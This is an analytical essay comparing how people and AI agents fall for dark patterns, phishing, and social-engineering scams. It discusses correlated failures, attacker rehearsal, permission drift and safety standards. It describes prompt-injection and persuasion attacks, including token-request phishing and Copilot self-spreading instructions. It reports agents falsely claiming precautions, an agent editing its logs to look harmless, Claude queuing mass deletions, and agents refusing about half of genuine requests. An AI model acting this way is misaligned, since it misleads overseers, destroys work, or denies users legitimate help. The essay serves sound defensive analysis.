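### People and agents on the same websites

A strict human baseline requires people and agents to face the same deception while doing the same task. Most studies that meet this requirement use dark patterns, website designs that steer visitors into choices they did not intend. For example, a site may pre-tick the box for a paid subscription or word a question so confusingly that "no" means "yes". Dark patterns need not contain instructions to an agent, and only some of them cause subversion, such as by getting an agent to buy a warranty its user did not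 want.

In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to add such designs to 55 real websites, mostly those of shops, restaurants and travel companies. They told 29 participants only that they were taking part in a simulated shopping experiment, and 25 of them believed the designs came from the websites. The participants avoided 67.5% of the designs. Five agents avoided between 62.4% and 68.3%, and the researchers detected no overall difference between people and agents.

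Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, got a very different result. They tested six agents and 200 people on deceptive designs, using 600 tasks on artificial websites and 100 on saved copies of real ones. The designs deceived people in 31.0% of the tasks on artificial websites and 33.4% of those on real ones. Every agent was deceived much more often, at rates of 59.6% to 78.5% on the artificial websites and 55.0% to 71.4% on the real ones. The paper's headline figure of over 70% fits four of the six agents on the artificial websites but only one on the real ones. When the researchers removed the designs from the artificial websites, the agents completed nearly every task, so the tasks were not too hard for them.

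Three models appear in both studies, which helps explain the disagreement. The table shows how often the designs deceived agents running on those models and how often they deceived people. The first column excludes cases where the person or agent never responded to the design.

| | Guo and colleagues | Cuvin and colleagues, artificial sites | Cuvin and colleagues, real sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32.5% | 31.0% | 33.4% |
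| GPT-5 | 31.7% | 70.8% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.2% | 75.6% | 68.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.0% and 37.6%, in two agents | 68.3% | 67.5% |

The choice of models cannot be the main reason the studies disagree, because the same models did about twice as badly in the second study. Differences between the people tested cannot be the main reason either, because both groups fell for about a third of the designs. The remaining explanations are differences in the software around the models and in the deceptive designs.

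The software probably accounts for part of the gap. Guo and colleagues ran GPT-5 and Gemini in Browser Use, a widely used program that gives the model a list of a page's buttons and links as well as a picture of the page. Cuvin and colleagues ran the same two models in a simpler program. Their most resistant agent, which combined Browser Use with OpenAI's o3, still fell for 55.0% of the designs on real websites.

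The deception differed more. Both studies included false signs of popularity, such as invented reviews or claims about what other customers are buying. These fooled Guo and colleagues' agents only 6% to 7% of the time, but fooled Cuvin and colleagues' agents 60% to 94% of the time. In Guo and colleagues' example, the false claim promoted a free trial unrelated to the task, next to a button marked "No, thanks", so an agent could avoid it by sticking to what its user wanted. A false claim is much harder to ignore when it concerns the decision the user has delegated.

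In one of Cuvin and colleagues' tasks, the user asks for the best air fryer, and a pop-up urges visitors to buy a particular one before it disappears. With a low reasoning limit, Gemini 2.5 Flash dismissed the pop-up as marketing and bought a different model. With a higher limit, it closed the pop-up but later decided that the message might be a clue to a good product, and bought the advertised one. Across the tasks, increasing the reasoning limit from 256 to 16,384 tokens raised the deception success rate from about 38% to 71%.

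However, greater ability may not itself make an agent more gullible. Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* that weak agents often escaped a deception because they got stuck or gave up before it could work. An agent with more time to reason gets further into the task and encounters more of the deceptions.

Neither group of people represents the public. Guo and colleagues' participants were 18 to 37 years old, well educated, and shopped online at least once a week. Earlier studies found that older and less educated people are more susceptible to some of these designs. The sample was also too small to show whether people and agents differ on any one type of design. People avoided 44% of pre-selected options and the agent running on Gemini avoided 13%, but even that difference was not statistically significant after the researchers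 corrected for the number of comparisons.

### People watching an agent work

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared people working alone with people supervising an agent. They built 16 websites, each with one deceptive design. Each of the 22 participants completed eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's browser agent Operator on the other eight by watching a recording they could pause or stop.

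The paper's text states that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its results table shows improvement in ten, no change in four and a worse result in two. Averaged over the 16 designs, people avoided them 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising.

Supervisors avoided more of the deceptive designs, although they were no more likely to notice them. They reported noticing none in 66% of tasks, compared with 59% when they worked alone, and many looked only at the product or page that the agent had chosen. They did better largely because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them, even if they had not recognised the trick.

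When Operator ran without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five. The supervisors did worst on those five. For example, only a quarter of them avoided an unnecessary account registration, and a third found hidden information. Operator correctly identified when a human decision was needed, but the supervisors often made the wrong decision.

Tang and colleagues' results look much better for human supervision than Anthropic's, but their participants had an easier task. They watched eight short recordings and could stop any of them without losing work, and stopping often counted as success. In a long programming session, permission requests interrupt people who want to finish something else. The results for individual designs are also uncertain, because each condition had only about 11 people per design.

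### Persuasive strangers and newer models

The agents in these comparisons ran on models from 2024 and 2025. Two studies from late 2026 tested newer agents against the kind of deception an office assistant would face. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) first tested six email agents on phishing messages from older public collections. The agents detected all of the messages and complied with none.

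The researchers then had a model write new emails, observe how an agent responded, and revise its own writing instructions. They banned explicit commands to override the agent's instructions, so the emails had to work by persuasion. Four of the six agents did much worse against these emails, but Claude Sonnet 5 caught every one, including those developed against other agents. The researchers also combined what they had learned into one set of writing instructions and tested emails written with it on nine more agents. Four of these agents caught fewer than 10% of the emails and complied with more than 45%.

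The most effective emails tended to present a malicious request as the next step in work already under way. In one, a supposed colleague thanks the recipient for progress on a software migration and asks for the access token needed to finish it. Emails that relied on authority and urgency, which security courses teach people to look for, were less effective. GPT-5.4 caught 25% of the emails at first, and all of them after the researchers rewrote their instructions to use those two techniques instead. In the hospital study, people similarly fell for a dull message about vacation policy far more often than for one about a password.

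Tan and colleagues gave agents small batches of single emails and scored the actions they chose and the replies they drafted, but did not let the agents act or send anything. They counted an email as detected if the agent archived or ignored it. They recruited no human participants, so the results don't show how often people would have fallen for the same messages.

*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested longer conversations. An attacker played by GPT-5.4 pretends to be someone the user knows or has reason to trust, and tries to get money or passwords from the user's agent. It may begin by asking for $50 for parking and work up to a $3,000 deposit for surgery. The agent can use simulated payment, messaging and shopping apps, and in the easier scenarios it can check the story by contacting the user's family.

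Attacks in Chinese succeeded 16.9% of the time against GPT-6, 18.1% against GPT-5.4, 35.0% against Claude Opus 4.6 and 84.3% against Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In English, where the researchers did not test GPT-6, the rates ranged from 38.8% to 94.4%. GPT-5.4's rate was 43.1% in English, so a result in one language may not hold in another.

The agents rarely used the checks available to them. Every model verified fewer than 32% of the suspicious claims it encountered, and GPT-6 verified 13.8%. Attacks succeeded much more often when the attacker knew more about the user and the agent had no way to check. Some agents also falsely claimed to have taken precautions, such as calling the police.

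Attackers' success rate could also be low because an agent is too cautious. When He and colleagues gave the agents genuine requests from real contacts, GPT-5.4 refused 45% of them. Adding safety instructions cut the attackers' success against GPT-5.4 in Chinese to 0.6%, but raised its refusals of genuine requests to 55%. A comparison with people would need both the attackers' success rate and the refusal rate for genuine requests, since an employee who refused half of the company's legitimate requests would not be doing the job adequately.

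### Which people to compare with

Ersoy and colleagues built TrickyArena, a set of four artificial websites with 14 deceptive designs, and found that six agents fell for a single design 41% of the time on average. Reviewers at a leading security conference accepted the paper but noted that it had no human baseline. They wrote that the problem would perhaps be less concerning if people fell for the designs about as often.

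Ersoy and colleagues agreed that a human baseline would help, but said they could not take one from earlier studies because those used different designs, websites and tasks. They left a new study for future work. It would need participants who matched the population in age, education, employment and daily internet use. Researchers would also have to hide the study's purpose, because people who suspect a trick behave more carefully than usual.

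They are right to be cautious about borrowing a figure. In Guo and colleagues' study, people avoided every design that made one button more prominent than another, but only 17.6% of those that hid information. An average over several designs therefore depends on how many of each type the researchers include. People might do better or worse than TrickyArena's 41% on the same websites.

Even on identical tasks, the baseline would depend on which people the researchers chose and what support they had.

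| Possible baseline | Relevant evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| An average user | People fell for about a third of the deceptive designs in two studies | The participants were not typical of the public |
| A trained professional | Phishing training lowered failure by 1.7 percentage points; professional testers approved 86.4% of dangerous commands | Training in security may not improve performance in the task at hand |
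| An employee backed by an organisation's checks | Employees' combined reports can reveal a phishing campaign | The workplace studies measured clicks, not the losses that remained after every check |

"Professional" can also describe people with different kinds of expertise. Anthropic's testers were professionals at testing software, and the hospital's employees had taken a security course. Neither group consisted of security specialists with time to investigate a suspicious request, who might do much better.

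For a company, the third baseline is often the most relevant, because employees rarely face an attacker alone. In the ETH Zurich study, staff could report suspicious emails with a button, and their combined reports revealed new phishing campaigns quickly without creating too much work for the company. One employee's mistake matters less if a colleague's report leads the company to block the email.

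Suppose a payroll clerk falls for 30% of fraudulent requests, and the company's later checks miss 5% of the clerk's mistakes. The company then loses money in 1.5% of attacks. An agent that falls for only 15% of the same requests would halve the loss rate to 0.75% if the later checks stayed the same. But if the company lets the agent make payments without a second approval or any other check, the loss rate rises to 15%, ten times the clerk's.

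## Whether human fallibility justifies a lower standard for agents

A payroll clerk who falls for 30% of fraudulent requests can still do a useful job if later checks catch most of the mistakes. The case for holding agents to a human standard generalises from examples like this:

1. Strangers can manipulate people, even trained ones.
2. Organisations still trust people with valuable tasks.
3. This trust is acceptable because limits and checks contain the damage when someone believes a lie.
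4. Organisations can put agents under the same limits and checks.
5. An agent therefore only has to resist manipulation about as well as a person in the same job.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption, usually unstated, that a person and an agent will do the same total damage if they fall for the same share of attacks under the same limits. Most of the serious objections are to this assumption.

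The most persuasive example is the customer-service worker in OpenAI's March 2026 post. Customers may lie to the worker or even threaten them. The employer expects some of the lies to succeed, so it caps refunds. Its software also flags likely phishing. Nobody demands proof that no customer can fool the worker. OpenAI recommends that developers build the controls a person would need in the agent's position.

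OpenAI uses the comparison with humans to argue for limits, and does not say how much gullibility is acceptable in an agent. It expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a person, but adds that this isn't always feasible or cost-effective.

Anthropic applied a human standard more directly. Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, it spent several months testing whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". Auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure, including the test in which it blocked 89% of dangerous commands and people rejected 13.6%. In October the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps. The test results are good evidence that auto mode improves on what users were doing before, but they don't show that missing 11% of dangerous commands is acceptable,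 because the people in the comparison rejected so few.

### Copies that fail together

Suppose a fraudulent email reaches 10,000 employees, and each has an independent 2% chance of falling for it. About 200 will, and the number will almost always be between 160 and 240. Now suppose the company replaces them with 10,000 copies of one agent that all respond alike. Each copy still has a 2% chance of falling for a new fraud, but either every copy falls for it or none does.

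If each mistake costs $1,000, the expected loss is $200,000 for both companies. The company with employees can budget for that, but the company with agents has a 98% chance of losing nothing and a 2% chance of losing $10 million. If a new fraud arrives every month, the company with agents has about a 22% chance of losing $10 million at least once in a year.

Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes, since copies can have different instructions and their responses vary at random. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for the cases in between. If *N* agents make errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of *ρ*, the variance of their average error is

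(1 − *ρ*)σ²/*N* + *ρ*σ².

The first term shrinks as the number of agents grows, but the second stays the same however many there are. Applying the formula to the 10,000 agents, where σ² is 0.02 × 0.98, gives these results:

| Correlation between failures | Expected number of failures | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 141 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 443 |
| 1 | 200 | 1,400 |

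Even a correlation of 0.01, which a test of individual agents would never reveal, makes the spread ten times as large.

Ross and colleagues measured the correlation between seven models' trading decisions in 64 scenarios. After they removed the part of each decision that responded correctly to the price, the remainder was more strongly correlated between more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Averaging over any number of such models would remove only about half of a single model's variance. In simulated markets, the models made prices more accurate when their information was good. When they all read the same misleading commentary, pricing errors rose to between five and seven times the baseline. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows whether the same pattern holds for agents that read mail.

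Research on deliberate attacks suggests that using different models helps, but less than it might seem. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, counted how many different attacks it takes to break every model in a group. For eight models from five developers, the average was about 5.4. The average fell to 3.8 after further training on the outputs of two leading models, a common way to improve smaller ones. In another group, this kind of training reduced the models' individual robustness by 5.3% but their collective robustness by 15%, so testing each model separately would have missed most of the change. These attacks were attempts to obtain harmful content, so the figures may differ for prompt injection.

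People share weaknesses too. In the hospital study, an email about vacation policy fooled far more staff than one about a password, so the staff's failures were not independent. But even the vacation email fooled fewer than a third of them, whereas an attacker who finds a story that fools one copy of an agent may be able to use it on nearly all the others.

Shared weaknesses also undermine the common safeguard of having a second person approve what the first one does. If two clerks each miss 2% of frauds independently, both will miss only 0.04%. If the second clerk is a copy of the first that misses the same frauds, the rate stays at 2%. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls this "monoculture collapse" and warns that the copies' agreement can look like confirmation. Two agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) came close to this. Both correctly refused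 a manipulative email, but they relied on the same faulty check and reinforced each other's confidence. The check was to ask a chat account to confirm its own identity, even though an attacker might have taken over the account.

The main reply is that a developer can also repair every copy at once. When Anthropic learned that Claude's chat assistant could leak data by following links, it fixed the flaw for all users by changing one tool. By contrast, training people who had clicked on a phishing email lowered their later failure rate by only 1.7 percentage points. Over several years, a workforce of identical agents could therefore become much safer than a workforce of people.

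But a repair comes only after someone notices the problem, and by then the $10 million may be gone. Some faults also have no quick repair. Willison describes an attack, found by Håkon Måløy, in which hidden instructions in a document could make Microsoft's Copilot for Word copy them into new documents. Those documents then affected anyone who used them as source material. Microsoft had 144 days to respond before Måløy published the attack, and no fix covered the whole class of attacks.

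### Rehearsal in private

In the example of the 10,000 agents, the expected losses are equal only if the attacker picks a fraud at random. An attacker who can buy the same agent can test emails on it privately first. If 2% of the emails an attacker might write always work on the agent and the rest never do, finding one that works takes 50 tries on average. The attacker then sends only that email, which works on all 10,000 copies, so the 2% failure rate no longer predicts the loss even though it was measured correctly.

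A fraudster who wants to deceive a payroll clerk cannot buy a copy of the clerk to practise on. Fraudsters do refine their methods on one victim after another, and the essay on Schneier on Security mentions Depression-era gangs that built entire fake businesses to draw people in. But each victim may go to the police, and the next will react differently.

Developers can also rehearse attacks before release. OpenAI trained an AI attacker to search for weaknesses in its browser agent, and Apollo Research's attacks helped Anthropic improve auto mode. The attacker still has an easier job, since one working message is enough, while the developer has to find all of them. After the improvements, auto mode still missed about half of the previously successful attacks that Apollo had withheld.

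A company can make an attacker's rehearsal less useful by relying on things the attacker cannot copy. If the office assistant sends bank details only when the approvals system has a matching entry, practising on an identical assistant will not create that entry. An email that fools every copy of the model can still fail to release any records.

### Speed and reach

The damage an agent does depends on how fast it works before someone stops it. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode blocked the commands. No outsider caused this, but an attacker who hijacked such an agent would have had the same reach.

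Expected harm also depends on the number of attempts and the average harm of each success, so an agent that is fooled at the same rate as a human can still do more harm. Suppose a clerk falls for 30% of fraudulent requests. An agent that answers mail day and night receives ten times as many, and each success does three times the harm before anyone notices. At the same 30% rate, the agent would cause 30 times the clerk's losses. To do no more damage than the clerk, it must fall for at most 1% of the requests.

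Limits that work for people may also fail to contain an agent. In OpenAI's example, suppose the employer caps each refund at $50. A worker who serves 60 customers a day can lose at most $3,000, even if every customer lies. An agent that handles 20,000 conversations a day could lose $1 million under the same cap. In theory, 333 workers could lose as much between them, but attackers would have to fool all 333, whereas they could reuse a story that worked on the agent in one conversation after another.

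Agents need stricter limits than human workers. A cap on each transaction protects an employer partly because different workers make different mistakes, whereas a single agent can repeat the same mistake across many transactions. An employer with one agent therefore also needs a cap on the total. For example, the payment system could stop all refunds after $20,000 in a day until a person has reviewed them. Ordinary code can enforce that limit even if the agent has been deceived. Honest customers will sometimes wait for their money, and an attacker could use up the allowance deliberately to cause these delays, but the employer knows the most it can lose before someone reviews the refunds.

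It also matters where a limit is enforced. A cap in the payment system works without a model having to recognise what the agent is doing. Anthropic has added "hard denies" to auto mode for a category of actions that includes sending code or secrets outside the organisation. Users have to leave auto mode or run such a command themselves. Anthropic says the classifier is designed never to approve these actions, but a model still has to recognise that an action belongs to the category.

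### Deterrence and liability

An employee who helps a thief may lose their job or go to prison, and a careless one may face discipline. An agent has no job or liberty to lose. If fear of consequences helps make people careful, a person and an agent with the same test score could behave differently at work, where only the person has something at stake.

This objection applies more to employees who are dishonest than to those who are deceived. Someone who believes that the department head approved a refund sees no reason to be afraid. Fear may still lead a clerk to check twice, and the testers in Anthropic's study might have read the commands more carefully if they had had something of their own at risk. But agents also have an advantage over people, because nobody can bribe them or threaten their families.

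The law can hold someone else liable. *Autonomous Vehicles*, by the British walking charity Living Streets, explains that the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes corporations such as manufacturers responsible, rather than individual drivers. A manufacturer can change every car it has sold, so holding it liable may prevent more harm than holding drivers liable. The same could be true of agents, provided developers cannot use contracts to pass the losses on to their customers.

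Agents also leave better evidence than a clerk, who may have forgotten the details or be too embarrassed to report them. Software can record every message an agent read and every tool it called, which lets a company find all the payments affected by a fraud. However, one of the agents in AISI's tests edited its earlier public activity to look harmless, so the company has to keep the records where the agent cannot change them.

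### Context and the habit of pausing

The essay on Schneier on Security rejects the comparison for a different reason. It argues that people are less gullible than language models because people have three layers of defence. Instinct and culture help them judge tone, motive and risk, and make them especially careful about actions they cannot undo. They learn whom to trust from their experience of other people. Institutions give them training, procedures and someone to ask. Together, these layers help a worker recognise what is normal, who is asking, and what the job allows.

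People also have what the essay calls an "interruption reflex", which makes them stop and reconsider when something seems wrong. The essay argues that language models lack this reflex, tend to answer when they should admit ignorance, and try to please whoever is asking. Developers also train them mainly for average cases, while security depends on extreme ones. The essay repeats a story about an AI ordering system at Taco Bell that crashed when a customer asked for 18,000 cups of water, a request that would have made a human worker laugh.

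The security company Varonis gave an email agent called Pinchy a mailbox of fake company data and sent it phishing messages. According to TechRadar's *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into phishing attacks, with user data compromised*, models blocked malicious links but granted access to sensitive data when a request seemed urgent. They recognised the technical signs of an attack but did not check who was writing. In simulated scams run by He and colleagues, GPT-6 likewise checked fewer than one in seven suspicious claims.

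The essay's account of people is too flattering, though it grants that they "are fooled and manipulated all the time". Anthropic's professional testers had instincts, experience and training, yet they approved 86% of the dangerous commands. They became less likely to pause as the session went on, while auto mode's block rate stayed the same. For dull, repetitive checks, consistent attention may matter more than a sense of context.

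The essay's view of models is also dated. Schneier wrote in August 2025 that "we have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). That remains true if "secure" means immune, but the crude tricks in the essay, such as telling a model to ignore its instructions, now nearly always fail against the best models.

Some models may have begun to react to warning signs as people do. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports that adding a prompt injection to an otherwise ordinary scam lowered its success rate against Claude Opus 4.6 from 35.0% to 15.6%, apparently because noticing the injection made the model more suspicious of everything else. But the same addition raised the rate from 16.9% to 42.5% for GPT-6 and from 18.1% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4. A company therefore cannot assume that its agent will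 become more suspicious, even if it uses a newer model.

Developers can build pauses into the software instead. In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The essay itself calls the missing reflex "a deficiency in engineering", which suggests engineers can correct it.

Pausing to ask for confirmation only helps if someone is available to answer. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had this problem during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but occasionally ask the company to confirm that it is safe to go. Claims Journal's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that the cars handled 7,000 dark signals successfully. But so many cars asked for confirmation at once that responses slowed, and stalled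 cars blocked the streets. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of cars could freeze together in an earthquake, flood or fire.

Each car's caution would have been sensible for a single driver. Agents that share a model could overwhelm their supervisors in the same way. If a new kind of email makes 10,000 assistants stop and ask on the same morning, people will either leave the questions unanswered or approve them without reading them.

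The essay ends with a conjecture that an agent can have only two of three qualities: speed, intelligence and security. In its example, a drive-through agent would be fast and secure if it were trained narrowly on food orders and referred everything else to a manager. Nobody has proved this trilemma, but it fits agent designs with guarantees, which gain security by giving up open-ended tasks. A human standard avoids the trilemma by accepting less security, so it matters most for agents whose owners will not give up speed or flexibility.

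### Normalization of deviance

Even a sensible standard can slip once people get used to success. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for what happens when an organisation breaks its own safety rules, suffers no harm, and comes to regard the breach as normal. Her best-known case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after the rubber seals in a booster failed. Engineers had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights, but they judged each new result against previous flights instead of the original standard, so they gradually came to accept more damage.

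In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) discusses Rehberger's essay applying that concept to AI agents. Rehberger argues that companies let unreliable models take consequential actions, then relax their supervision because usually nothing goes wrong. They "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". Willison wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection until it had caused serious economic harm. He had predicted a Challenger disaster for programming agents in 2026, and in August he wrote that he would dearly like to be proved wrong.

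Claude Code users have drifted toward looser permission settings. In June 2026 about half of the active users of its command-line version had written rules that approve some commands in advance, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Most of these rules were broad enough to permit almost any command. Sixty-two per cent of users had at some point switched off the permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. Presumably few of them suffered a disaster as a result, since they would then have changed the settings back.

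People drift into ignoring safeguards even without AI. *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance* (Schneier, 2016) begins with a plane crash whose pilots had repeatedly ignored procedures, checklists and warning signs. Human complacency is therefore a reason to distrust human supervision as well as agents, and supporters of auto mode can reasonably point out that a thousand safe commands do not make a classifier less likely to catch an unsafe one.

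However, a standard based on human performance falls when people become complacent. If an agent must be as safe as the average user, and the average user grows less careful every month, the agent can pass without improving, or even while getting worse. Something similar happened at NASA, where each decision lowered the standard for the next. A company can avoid this problem by fixing the required figure in advance. For the office assistant, it might decide that attackers who know the system and have 1,000 tries may obtain at most two records, and keep that figure even if the clerks become careless.

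### The cost of waiting for a proof

Demanding too much can also be dangerous. If a company refuses to use an agent until someone proves it secure, people keep doing the work, with all their known weaknesses. The blog post *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7* acknowledges that auto mode is not entirely safe, but says that many people had been clicking yes mostly without thinking, "which isn't safe either".

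Suppose a clerk falls for 30% of fraudulent requests, an agent falls for 15%, and later checks miss 5% of the mistakes either one makes. If the company faces 1,000 fraudulent requests a year and loses $10,000 each time one gets through, the clerk costs it $150,000 a year and the agent $75,000. Each year the company keeps the clerk while waiting for a security proof, it loses an extra $75,000. This calculation assumes that the agent's mistakes are no more correlated than the clerk's and that attackers do not exploit its weaknesses more intensively. The objections above give reasons to doubt both assumptions.

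A company can also restrict an agent's access instead of waiting for a proof or accepting the agent as it is. Willison prefers auto mode to constant requests for approval, but leading models' skill at getting through firewalls made him more determined to find a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. This is already possible for much of an agent's work. A company might let the assistant draft replies to every message but not open the personnel database, and look for a stronger guarantee only for database access.

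### Self-driving cars

People have argued for years about whether self-driving cars should be as safe as human drivers or much safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives the best-known argument for the lower standard. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled 500 possible futures for American roads. In one, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020, improve with experience until they are about 90% safer, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators hold the cars back until they are nearly perfect in 2040, and the cars save 580,000 lives by 2070. Early introduction saved more lives over the long term in every future they examined. Kalra added that a backlash against an early crash could halt the industry, so the right standard probably lies between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

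Britain has chosen a standard for self-driving cars that is higher than the average human driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. A government consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposes that the cars should be as safe as a "careful and competent" driver. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought even this standard was too low for machines. The government replies that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that demanding one would delay the safety benefits. The law also requires self-driving cars to make British roads safer overall.

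Both parts of that rule would improve the human standard for agents. The company should compare the office assistant with a careful clerk who has time to check a request, not with a tired user clicking through prompts. It should also ask whether its total losses fall, because an agent can perform as well as the clerk on each message and still lose more money.

Driverless cars also show that machines can far exceed a human standard. Waymo reports that over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers.

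Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that being safer than people is necessary but not enough. One reason is what they call a risk subsidy. New cars with both automatic emergency braking and self-driving software may crash less than older cars even if the software makes them more dangerous, because the braking prevents more crashes than the software adds. The fair comparison is with a person driving the same new car. A company could make the same mistake with the office assistant. If it introduces the assistant and a strict approvals system together, fraud may fall, but it might have fallen further with a clerk using the same approvals system.

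They also object to moving risk from one group to another. Road deaths might fall overall while pedestrian deaths rose. Similarly, an agent could reduce a company's losses from fraud while exposing more of its employees' private records, and an average would hide the change.

Their warning about shared failures has proved accurate. In 2024 they wrote that a large power cut or a bad software update could disable hundreds of cars at once, which rarely happens to human drivers. The San Francisco power cut came the following year. In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars because their software could fail to recognise freeway construction zones and closed ramps. Every one of them had the fault, according to the American road safety regulator (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026). In November, Rivers reported the recall of all 4,488 of the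 company's driverless vehicles (*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Cars had entered closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Waymo's average safety record is excellent, but a single figure for that average does not show the faults its whole fleet shared.

The comparison with self-driving cars fails because attackers can study an agent and target its weaknesses, while road hazards do not adapt to the driver. As long as next year's roads and weather resemble this year's, a safety record over 270 million miles is strong evidence about the next million. Safely handling 270 million ordinary emails is much weaker evidence that an agent will safely handle one written by an attacker who has studied it.

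Attackers' ability to adapt also weakens the case for releasing agents early. In RAND's model, cars improve with experience and nothing on the road adapts to them. Once a company releases an agent, attackers learn from experience too. A thief who learns that an office assistant overlooks forged approvals has a reason to forge them, whereas a driver who learns that Waymo's cars overlook closed lanes has no reason to close one. A regulator can reasonably rely on last year's crash figures for a car whose software has not changed, but last year's attack success rate may understate the current rate for an unchanged agent.

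## How strict a standard for which actions: proposals, official guidance and law

A company that combines the two standards has to decide which actions need proof and which need only measured resistance to attack. For the office assistant, the result might look like this:

| Action | Worst likely result | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Emailing bank details outside the company | A theft that nobody can reverse | Code blocks the email unless the approvals system has a matching entry, with a proof that covers every message |
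| Changing the account that receives an employee's salary | A month's salary goes to a thief | The same, plus confirmation from the employee by another route |
| Answering a question about office policy | A wrong or embarrassing reply | A low success rate in tests by adaptive attackers |
| Adding a meeting to the calendar | A wasted half hour | Occasional checks and an undo button |

This middle position partly answers the demand for complete protection. Willison (2025) rejects the common argument that, since no security fix is perfect, a defence against prompt injection is worth having if it works 99% of the time. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection every time when programmers apply them correctly, and a programmer who has made a mistake can correct it and restore full protection. Nobody has a comparable fix for a model that acts on a false email, but a company can require complete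 protection for sending bank details without requiring it for everything the assistant does.

### Comparing the cost of blocking with the expected loss

A simple calculation helps to decide which actions need the stricter standard. Suppose one request in 1,000 for an employee's bank details is fraudulent, and the assistant cannot tell which. Granting a fraudulent request leads to a breach that costs $100,000. If the software blocks the request instead, a clerk spends a few minutes checking it by phone, which costs $5. Granting requests automatically has an expected cost of

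0.001 × $100,000 = $100

per request, so blocking is much cheaper.

Now suppose the request is for a meeting. One in 1,000 is again fraudulent, but a fake meeting wastes only $20 of somebody's time before they delete it. The expected loss is two cents per request, so it isn't worth spending $5 to avoid.

If *p* is the chance of fraud, *L* the loss and *c* the cost of blocking, blocking is cheaper when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. The company rarely knows *p* accurately, but a rough estimate is enough in these two cases. The fraud rate would have to be 20 times lower before the assistant should send bank details automatically, and 250 times higher before it should stop accepting meetings.

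The company could also add an automatic check. Suppose it costs $1 per request, never stops an honest request, and catches a share *r* of the fraudulent ones. The expected cost is $1 + (1 − *r*) × $100. Auto mode's improved classifier caught 93% of Apollo's attacks. A check that caught the same share of frauds would bring the expected cost to $8, so sending every request to the clerk would still be better. The break-even point is 96%, and at 99% the cost falls to $2, which makes the check the best choice. A few percentage points of reliability can therefore determine whether an agent should have a permission, which is one reason to prefer a lookup in the approvals system to a model's judgement.

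### Rare, very large losses

The same calculation works badly when the worst outcome is rare and enormous. Suppose an attacker who subverted an electricity company's agent could cause $1 billion of damage, and blocking a risky action still costs $5. Allowing the action makes sense only if the chance of subversion is below 1 in 200 million. By the 3/*n* rule, testers would need about 600 million independent attack attempts with no successes to support that figure with 95% confidence. Even then, the result would apply only to attacks like the ones they tried.

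Past losses are a poor guide too. Suppose 999 in 1,000 breaches cost $100,000 each, and the other costs $1 billion. The average is about $1.1 million, but a company that has recorded 100 breaches has a 90% chance of having seen only small ones. In that case it would probably estimate the average at $100,000, which is eleven times too low.

The company may also have little reason to care about the largest losses, since it cannot lose more than it owns. If a company with $10 million in assets causes $1 billion of damage, it goes bankrupt and other people bear nearly all the loss. If each action has a 1 in 10 million chance of subversion, the expected damage per action is $100, but the company's share is only $1, so it saves money by not spending $5 to prevent it.

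For such actions, an upper limit on the possible loss is more useful than an estimate of the average loss. The operator can forbid the action, cap its effects in code, or require a proof that no outsider can trigger it. The case for a limit is stronger when copies of one agent can fail together, because many small losses can then add up to one large one.

### The model as an untrusted component

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues for putting these strict controls outside the model and treating the model as potentially hostile, as an operating system treats every program it runs. The paper analyses eleven real attacks on agents using five principles from older security research. The last column shows how many of the attacks broke each principle, according to the paper's summary table.

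| Principle | What it requires | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Each component has only the permissions its task needs | 6 |
| Tamper resistance | Attackers cannot alter the trusted parts of the system | 2 |
| Complete mediation | Trusted code checks every request, and no request can bypass it | 3 |
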